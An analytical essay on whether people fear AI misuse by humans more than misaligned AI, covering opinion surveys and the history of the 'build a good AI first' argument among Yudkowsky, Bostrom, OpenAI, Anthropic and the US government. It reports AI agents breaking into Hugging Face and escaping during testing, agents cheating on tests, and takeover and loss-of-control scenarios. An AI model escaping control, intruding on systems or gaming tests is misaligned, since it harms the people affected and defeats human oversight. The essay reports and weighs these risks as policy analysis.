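Judging by stories about AI, one might expect people to fear the machine more than the user. In the best-known films about AI, machines turn on people, and some news coverage is similar. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies of the subject, including Sanguinetti and Palomo's analysis of newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They found that coverage often presented AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control, and that it became more negative after the launch.

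Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism about AI in three decades of *New York Times* articles, though their study ended well before ChatGPT. Cave and co-authors identified four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI in Britain, and most of the eight tended to provoke anxiety.

If headlines and films like these decided what people feared, we would expect more people to fear the machine. They might still explain why as many as a third of Americans chose it. They might also have the opposite effect, because someone who has seen a robot uprising in a dozen films may dismiss the idea as fiction. We can't tell which from a study of headlines, because it measures what newspapers print, not what readers take from it.

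Li and colleagues reasonably suggest that people may rate failures in the use of AI as likely because they have read about them in the news. In an earlier analysis of publicly reported incidents, they had found that such failures were the most common kind.

### The harms so far

That same analysis raises the possibility that people are right. Fearing the user more than the machine is sensible if most of the AI harm in the news comes from how people use AI.

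The incident records only partly support this. Li and colleagues' category of use-related failures includes criminals and propagandists, but also a lawyer who files a chatbot's work without checking it and students who hand in essays they didn't write. The lawyer and the students are hardly bad actors. The failures that most often affected users themselves, such as the invention of false information, came from how companies had developed and tested the systems. So the incidents give people good reason to worry about human behaviour in general, but somewhat less reason to worry about malicious users.

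The *MIT AI Risk Repository*, which Slattery and co-authors compiled, collects the risks described in existing lists and sorts them by subject and by cause, including whether a human or an AI brings the harm about. Each entry is a risk that somebody has written about, whether or not it has ever happened. If ten papers describe an AI takeover, that could add ten entries even if no takeover has occurred. A tally of human and AI causes would therefore show where researchers have directed their attention. It wouldn't show how much harm each cause has done, so we can't use it to test whether the public has judged the harm correctly.

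Incident records do at least concern real events, but they have three weaknesses as a guide to the future.

- They depend on publicity. A fake video of a celebrity is public by design, while an agent that cheats on a test inside a company may never reach a journalist.
- A simple count gives a student's essay the same weight as a broken power grid.
- They describe the systems that existed at the time. An AI that isn't capable of escaping from a test will never appear in the records as an escapee, whatever it would do if it could.

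The third weakness matters most here. A lack of serious incidents caused by AI itself could mean that AI systems are well behaved, or that until recently they were too weak to do much damage. For years, it was impossible to tell from the records which explanation was right. The Hugging Face intrusion that followed is only one episode and doesn't make rogue agents more common than fraudsters, but it does show how quickly a kind of incident missing from the records can appear.

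The public's ranking therefore roughly matches the reported harms. That people formed the ranking by noticing those harms is plausible but untested.

### Where researchers agree with the public

On the whole, people who study AI rank the two dangers in the same order as the public does. This suggests that not understanding the machine isn't the only reason people fear the user more.

Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate the same 71 statements about AI in ten years' time. They converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. Four of the statements directly concern the two fears.

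| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Personal risk, public | Personal risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +90.5 | +68.4 | +77.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 | +57.2 | +43.9 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 | +39.3 | +23.3 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | +42.3 | +30.7 |

In this survey, both the public and the experts put criminal misuse well ahead of loss of control, the experts by a much wider margin. On likelihood, the gap was about 50 points among the public and about 115 among the experts.

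Both groups gave the destruction of humanity a lower risk rating than criminal misuse. They can't have thought extinction would be less harmful, so they presumably didn't expect it to happen. The experts' figures are also rough, because each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, and an average of about 25 experts rated each one. Even so, a gap of 115 points is hard to attribute to chance.

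A much larger survey suggests the same. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories.

Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent. Another 9.9 per cent described incorrect or inappropriate use, and 8.8 per cent described misinformation. Only 4.0 per cent mentioned alignment and control, and 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Adding the smaller categories for superintelligent or sentient AI and for human disempowerment brings the total to at most 10.4 per cent, just below malicious use alone. One researcher wrote, "I am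 not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and said the real problem was people using much stupider AI for their own benefit.

Americans who answered a similar question from Pew named control more often than nefarious use, so researchers seem more worried about bad actors, relative to the AI itself, than the public is. The comparison is rough because O'Donovan and colleagues, unlike Pew, counted complaints about regulation separately.

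O'Donovan and colleagues read too much into the 3 per cent figure when they use it to challenge what they see as the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure comes from an open-ended question, and nearly nine in ten researchers didn't mention malicious use in their answers either.

They criticise a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, for making the opposite choice. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. The objection is fair, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone good at predicting humanity's future. But a researcher could believe that there is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction and still name fake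 news as their main worry, because fake news is already here. A question about the single greatest worry wouldn't reveal that belief, so neither survey can replace the other.

Researchers and the public also share many everyday worries. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents with the British public, using a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. When asked to pick AI's negative effects from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that in America, 66 per cent of adults and 70 per cent of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. About two-thirds of the experts were also highly concerned about AI being used to impersonate people, as was a larger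 share of the public.

The two groups differ much more over whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In the comparison with Britain, 28 per cent of the public thought they did, against 9 per cent of researchers.

### Where voters worry more

Researchers mostly share the public's ranking but not its level of alarm. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in alarm for each kind of risk in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 scenarios that might occur within a decade or two. Participants rated each scenario's likelihood from 0 to 100 per cent and its impact from negligible to catastrophic.

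Three of the scenarios concerned misuse: a terrorist attack with a biological or chemical weapon, a terrorist attack with autonomous AI weapons, and major cyberattacks on civilians. Three were existential: an AI that overtakes the world's governments, the collapse of civilisation, and human extinction.

Voters rated the 18 risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The disagreement, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues express with a number called β, was especially large for some kinds of risk.

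β is a regression coefficient, which here gives the size of the difference between voters and experts in a statistical model. Zero would mean no difference, and a positive number means that voters gave the higher ratings. For misuse, β was 0.595 for damage and 0.319 for likelihood, relative to the other risks. In other words, voters worried more than experts in general, and more again about misuse. For existential risks, β was 0.656 for likelihood.

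These numbers are model coefficients, not percentages. The type of model that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe usually works with the logarithm of the odds. If their figures are on that scale, a β of 0.319 would raise a likelihood of 50 per cent to about 58 per cent, and a β of 0.656 would raise it to about 66 per cent. These percentages only illustrate the size of the differences, and voters and experts didn't give them as answers.

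Voters worry more than experts do about both the misuse of AI and existential risks from it. On likelihood, they differed from experts about twice as much over existential risks as over misuse, though the two values are uncertain enough that this could be chance. The existential figure suggests that voters are not so preoccupied with terrorists that they dismiss the danger from AI itself.

Still, β compares voters with experts, so it doesn't show which danger voters themselves feared more. The existential scenarios are also an imperfect measure of fear of misalignment. In the first, the AI takes power for itself, but the extinction question doesn't specify a cause, and a voter might have imagined a war or a terrorist with a virus.

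The survey has other limits. It took place less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, long before AI agents were in wide use. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers and only 120 took part, so those experts may have been more worried or more relaxed about AI than most. They also weighted the answers of 396 voters to match the electorate, which made the results about as precise as those from a random sample of 140. The broad differences between the groups are probably real, but the exact values of β are not very reliable.

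All of these surveys of researchers also predate the Hugging Face intrusion, so researchers may have changed their minds since.

### Is the public's ranking a mistake?

The argument against the ranking is that people have confused the most common danger with the biggest one. Both the voters and the experts in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey rated existential risks as less likely than other risks but more damaging. A sensible ranking has to consider both, for instance by multiplying the chance of a harm by its size.

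Suppose misuse is certain to kill 1,000 people over the next decade, while loss of control has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 100 million. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 from misuse and 100,000 from loss of control, so loss of control is a hundred times worse by this measure even though it will almost certainly never happen. If familiarity explains the public's ranking, people would underrate this kind of danger because nobody has lived through it.

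I made these numbers up only to show the structure of the argument, and it is very sensitive to them.

 With a one-in-a-million chance of losing control, the expected deaths fall to 100 and misuse is the bigger danger again.

The comparison is also unfair because it sets everyday misuse against the worst kind of misalignment, when misuse can be catastrophic too. Two of the three misuse scenarios that so alarmed voters in 2023 were terrorist attacks, and voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think financial meltdown and geopolitical conflict likely. A catastrophe from misuse requires fewer new things to happen than one from misalignment. People who want to kill large numbers of strangers already exist, and they would need only a sufficiently capable AI that follows their instructions. A catastrophe from misalignment requires an AI that has the wrong aims, acts on them and defeats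 every attempt to stop it.

Researchers' agreement gives the public's ranking a little more support, because it makes simple ignorance an unlikely explanation. But people who publish AI papers aren't usually experts on terrorism, and they read the same news as everyone else, so they may share the public's blind spots.

Fearing the user more than the machine looks sound for the AI systems of the past few years. It may not be for much more capable systems, depending on what they turn out to be like, and researchers disagree about that. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-level abilities, is inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). Much of the disagreement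 about whom to fear seems to be about how capable AI will become.

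## Where did the idea of building a good AI first come from?

The people who first argued for building a good AI before a bad one feared the AI itself more than the criminals or dictators who might use it. They made the argument in the early 2000s, when few others worried about either danger. Over the next 25 years, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government each adopted some version of it, each with a different rival in mind.

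### A safe machine before an unsafe one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he wanted to build a machine smarter than people as quickly as possible, because he assumed it would work out what was right and do it. He soon gave up that assumption, and the institute's aim became "Friendly AI", a system designed to keep pursuing goals that are good for people. The institute hoped to build one before somebody else built a superhuman AI without designing it this way.

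In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a small group should try to build a good AI first. He sorted the ways of dealing with a dangerous technology by how many people have to cooperate. Giving up the technology requires everyone, so a single defector ruins the plan. Slowing it down requires most people. Speeding up a safer alternative requires only one group with enough talent and money. A worried person with few political allies will therefore tend to try building the safer alternative.

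He thought being first mattered because an AI that could improve its own design might go very quickly from below human ability to far above it. The first system to do so would shape whatever came afterwards. A friendly one could protect people from later systems that weren't, but people would get no second chance to build a friendly one if the first was unfriendly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky usually pictured the rival AI builder as a decent person. People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he answered that it would cover the solar system in tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as a well-meaning programmer's botched AI might cover it in tiny smiley faces. He gave priority to worrying about brilliant, well-intentioned researchers with venture capital, because the outcome would be the same and they were far more likely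 to build an AI first.

The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, never built its AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that with anything like present methods, it makes no difference who builds it first. They want an international ban, which is close to the kind of plan Yudkowsky dismissed as unworkable in 2008.

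### What the leader would win

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the leading AI project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, his term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world.

His answer depended mainly on how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took minutes, hours or days, the leading project would probably finish before any competitor had started the same transition. If it took decades, competitors would have time to copy the leader or steal its methods, and several powerful systems would probably exist at the same time. If it took months or years, either outcome was possible.

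A project that expects the fast version has an obvious reason to want to be first. But Bostrom warned that projects afraid of being overtaken would spend less on safety. He favoured collaboration and proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Readers could conclude from his book either that they had to win the race or that they had to prevent it.

Two of those readers, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, later co-founded OpenAI. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended it in a February 2015 blog post that described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a second post, in March, he expressed concern about bad actors as well as the careless researchers Yudkowsky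 had described. He wrote that regulation would ideally slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, because so much would depend on the first such system.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

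Altman's three sentences contain nearly the whole argument for building a good AI first, though he gave no reason in them for thinking that Google would do worse than anyone else. Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Musk was more explicit about his fears, and wrote in a later email that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was afraid here of a successful AI in the hands of people he didn't trust.

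A month after the first email, Altman proposed a plan. His stated mission was "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", as recorded in the Tech Emails Files, which include exhibits from the later lawsuit between him and Musk. He wanted a small elite team and five leaders, including Musk and himself, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. Musk agreed to all of it.

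There is some tension between empowering every individual and letting five people run the project. The founders seem to have relied on legal structure to resolve it, with rules that would help keep the group good. In May Altman had suggested a non-profit through which the technology would belong to the world. In November he told Musk, in an email that OpenAI has since published, that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

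When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted AI to be widespread and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman replied that society already copes with the occasional Dr. Evil because most people are good and can contain him together. He thought that many AIs would stop the few bad actors in the same way. He was more worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, which might fall into Dr. Evil's hands or go wrong by itself.

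OpenAI first planned to guard against a bad actor in two ways. It would build general AI before Google did, and then give the technology away so that nobody, including OpenAI, could monopolise it.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Within a week the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had published a long objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). It opens with a parable in which thinkers of the 1920s worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but a small mistake in assembly would destroy half the world. They post the instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week somebody makes the mistake.

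He then turned to the Dr. Evil exchange. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Levy and Altman both spoke of somebody *using* a superintelligence, as if it were a household appliance. That assumes people will know how to control it.
2. If control is hard, Dr. Evil can't use the system either. A superintelligence that obeyed anyone at all, even him, would be better news than we have any right to expect.
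3. The contest that matters is therefore between a careful builder, whom Alexander calls Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good will test her system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wishes nobody harm and just wants to finish first.
4. Dr. Amoral is faster, because he skips the years of testing. In an even race he wins, and everyone gets an AI that nobody has made safe.
5. Dr. Good's hope is that the race won't be even. If the best researchers join her, she can build up a lead and spend it on testing.
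6. Publishing everything destroys that lead. Dr. Good works out how to build the system and pauses to check it, and Dr. Amoral downloads her work and switches it on.

Alexander accepted that openness would help if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it, because giving everyone the technology prevents one owner from becoming too powerful. Otherwise, openness lets the most careless person decide how fast everyone develops AI.

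Spreading the technology to defeat a villain also helps careless people, who probably outnumber villains. But Alexander's argument counts only against openness, not against building a good AI first, because Dr. Good still has to finish first and secrecy gives her a better chance.

OpenAI's founders drew much the same conclusion. An acquaintance sent Musk the essay around the new year and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk passed it on to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's head of research, who summarised the problem fairly. He wrote that if progress is sudden and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power to build the unsafe one. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to success. Sutskever took the word "open" to mean that everyone should share the benefits, not that OpenAI had to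 share the science, and Musk agreed.

Sutskever's summary describes an unscrupulous builder, which differs slightly from Alexander's version, where Dr. Amoral is merely in a hurry. Once OpenAI stopped planning to share the science, its protection against a monopoly depended much more on who controlled OpenAI.

### Who would control the good AI?

By 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more money and were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted control of it, at least at first. In September, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over *AGI* (artificial general intelligence). They reminded Musk of his own fear that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". They said that they shared this fear, and that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure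 in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation.

The phrase about a dictatorship comes from Sutskever and Brockman's email to Musk, though Tom's Hardware credits it to him. It is their description of what he feared, and he may have put it differently.

The founders set up OpenAI because they didn't trust a rival to control a powerful, obedient AI, but two years later they didn't trust one another to control one either. The argument for building a good AI first leaves open who in the well-meaning group would be in charge, and this question is more urgent if the AI is obedient.

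Musk left the board in February 2018, and in April OpenAI published its Charter. In it, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also said it had to be at the cutting edge, because arguing for safety alone wouldn't be enough. But OpenAI now also worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

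This departs from the email of May 2015 by allowing the good group to be somebody else. It is less clear how much it binds OpenAI, since OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help, and a company in a close race has a strong incentive to judge its rivals careless.

### What the trial settled

Many of the founders' emails are public because Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had paid for into a business. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages, which would go to a charitable trust.

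After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims. She also dismissed his claim that Microsoft, an early investor, had helped OpenAI break its obligations. Tom's Hardware reports that Musk's lawyers reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

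The jury never considered whether the founders had broken their promises to Musk or misused his donations. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the question of timing came first and ended the case. The verdict therefore supports neither people who say OpenAI kept to its mission nor those who say it abandoned the mission and escaped on a technicality.

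Both sides chose which emails to publish with a lawsuit in mind. OpenAI's collection, for instance, supports its claim that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself. The emails are still good evidence of what the founders told each other, because they date from years before the dispute.

### Anthropic's reasons for joining in

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic. The company published its reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). The paper argued that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that a race might lead companies or countries to deploy systems they couldn't trust. It warned that the result could be catastrophic, through either misalignment or an innocent mistake.

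Anthropic gave two main reasons for building frontier AI anyway. Some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers restricted to weaker ones would never see them. Some safety methods, such as having one AI criticise another, also work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that its research might speed up the technology it was worried about, but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind everyone else's.

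The argument requires only access to frontier models, so a company in second place could do the same research. Anthropic also acknowledged that making AI safe might turn out to be nearly impossible, in which case its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since denied that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" ever meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The idea is that Anthropic shows responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to copy them. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in it.

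He admits that this works better for a company at the front of the field, and that being there speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better behaviour (thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The disagreement is partly about how good the best current practices are. If they are nearly sufficient, spreading them is worth some extra speed, but Mowshowitz thinks it is a bad trade because he considers them woefully inadequate.

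### From one company to one country

During the 2020s, the argument about who should build AI first expanded from laboratories to countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China, and Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to secure the lead in AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).

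The Trump administration made a version of this idea official in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, much like the space race, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The administration proposed to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and get allies to adopt American technology.

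The plan also warns that malicious actors might misuse or steal American technology, and it calls for research into how AI systems work and how people can control them. But these are precautions, and the reason for hurrying is that a foreign competitor might win.

By this point the argument had lost most of its altruism. Altman and Musk had proposed to hold the first general AI in trust for everyone, while the administration promised benefits to America and its allies. The race also became a reason to remove regulation. In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard to replace state rules and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 79, Repeats Himself in Social Posts 40 Minutes Apart*. The next month he defended an executive order targeting state AI laws by describing the race as winner-take-all. The cognitive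 scientist Gary Marcus disputes that claim in *The core misconception that is driving American AI policy*, where he compares the two countries to Coke and Pepsi.

Anthropic often disagrees with the administration about regulation but shares the premise. In May 2026 it argued that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment".

The table sets out who "we" and the rival were in each version.

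| Version | Who "we" are | The feared rival | Fear of a person or a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000s | A small group that understands the danger | Clever, well-meaning researchers who don't | The machine |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Ideally, a collaboration that serves all humanity | Any project that wins without solving control, or that uses its lead for itself | Both, but chiefly the machine |
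| Altman and Musk, 2015 | A non-profit laboratory | Google and DeepMind | Both in public; in the emails, mainly the people who would control it |
| Alexander, 2015 | Dr. Good, who tests for as long as it takes | Dr. Amoral, who is in a hurry | The machine |
| Sutskever and Brockman, 2017 | An OpenAI that no single person controls | Hassabis, and potentially Musk | A person |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | OpenAI, or another careful project that is ahead of it | Developers in too much of a hurry, and anyone who would concentrate power | Both |
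| Anthropic, 2023 | A laboratory that studies frontier models in order to make them safe | Competitors who deploy systems they can't trust | Chiefly the machine |
| US government, 2025 | The United States and its allies | China | A state |

The rivals in the table are other researchers, large companies and a foreign government, not fraudsters or lone terrorists. An American who tells a pollster that he fears bad people with AI may well be thinking of the scams and fakes that topped the Clearer Thinking ratings, so his answer doesn't necessarily support the argument for building a good AI first. The worry about authoritarian control is much closer to that argument.

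### A call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), one of the people leading the race, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Two developments had convinced him, and both concerned the AI itself. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

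Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei hadn't supported the calls for a pause in 2023 because he thought the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be very useful.

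He still feared what people might do with AI. He warned against placing it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and said that coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, reports that he wanted the companies to have an antitrust waiver so that they could agree on limits, and that he suggested four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He also wanted stricter controls on chip exports. The column objects that this asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible, since a country with a bigger lead has more room to be careful, but China has little reason to accept an agreement designed to keep it behind. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development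 (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company, wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis, whose victory OpenAI's founders had once feared, also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back capabilities would help against misuse by customers, but would do much less about an AI that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

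Some critics doubted that these men should be setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He didn't think the industry should police itself, however sincere Amodei might be.

### Trump's refusal

Trump replied within a day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their models scared them and to stop pretending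 they needed permission.

Sacks has a point about permission, but Amodei's difficulty was that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

Trump also suggested that winning would help deal with the technology's risks, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. This extends the argument for building AI first from the danger of rivals to the danger of the AI itself. An American victory might well prevent a Chinese one, but Trump didn't explain how it would make an American AI obey Americans. Two weeks later he had dinner with Amodei (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*) and still opposed a slowdown, arguing that strict regulation could let China overtake the US.

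The administration did make some concessions. It agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei welcomed both in his November essay.

Meanwhile, the race continued. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that in early November a group that had examined Anthropic's progress said the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, in which he delayed the training of Anthropic's next flagship model and asked Congress for a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves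 itself. He still opposed stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thus accepts the build-it-first argument for his country, even though he rejects it as a description of his company.

Altman and Brockman replied a few hours later with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes them as wanting many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

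In 2015 Altman reasoned that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so the only choice was who went first. OpenAI's new promise doesn't refute that, because a company that holds back can't make others do the same. Altman and Brockman seem to recognise the problem. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment, and complained that OpenAI had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

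## Does the argument for building it first hold up?

In his email of May 2015, Altman went from doubting that anyone could stop AI to wanting someone other than Google to build it first. It takes at least six premises to get from one thought to the other:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever we do.
2. It matters greatly who builds it first.
3. We can hurry without giving up much safety.
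4. Our hurrying won't make our rivals hurry.
5. Whoever builds it first can stop others from building a bad one later.
6. "We" will use it well.

Each of these can be partly true, so the useful question is how far the argument can bend before it breaks.

### The six premises

The claim that somebody will build powerful AI is well supported if it means "some day". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 projects in 37 countries to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Rendall et al. oppose racing but accept that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run.

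The argument holds only if an ill-meaning group would get there soon enough for a well-meaning group's delay to matter, not just some day. Well-meaning people have misjudged a rival's progress before. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American one, but the Germans failed to build theirs. Einstein later said that if he had known they would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (*Newsweek*, 1947, quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

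Who builds it first would matter greatly if AI sped up research. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think technology is likely to advance by a century's worth in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal about five years of ordinary progress. But who builds the AI matters only if the builder controls it, as the table of four cases showed. The lead might also matter less than it seems. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to erase any advantage quickly.

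Anthropic says it works at the frontier because some safety research requires frontier models. If so, a group that falls behind loses some of its ability to make AI safe. But speed and safety compete for the same researchers and time, and the Uber engineers who switched off the emergency brake were also in a race. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for competitors to study safety together.

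Our haste may make a rival speed up, unless that rival is already moving as fast as it can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this response central to their case in *Against racing to AGI*. Eric Drexler's essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* explains how this can happen even if nobody wants a race, because what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other.

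A good AI in one country doesn't remove a bad one in another. The good AI's owner would have to find the other project and then persuade, intimidate or disarm the people running it, who may have nuclear weapons. Protecting everyone from criminals is a separate problem, and the first builder might be no better at it than anyone else if AI helps attackers more than defenders, as some analysts expect with new biological weapons.

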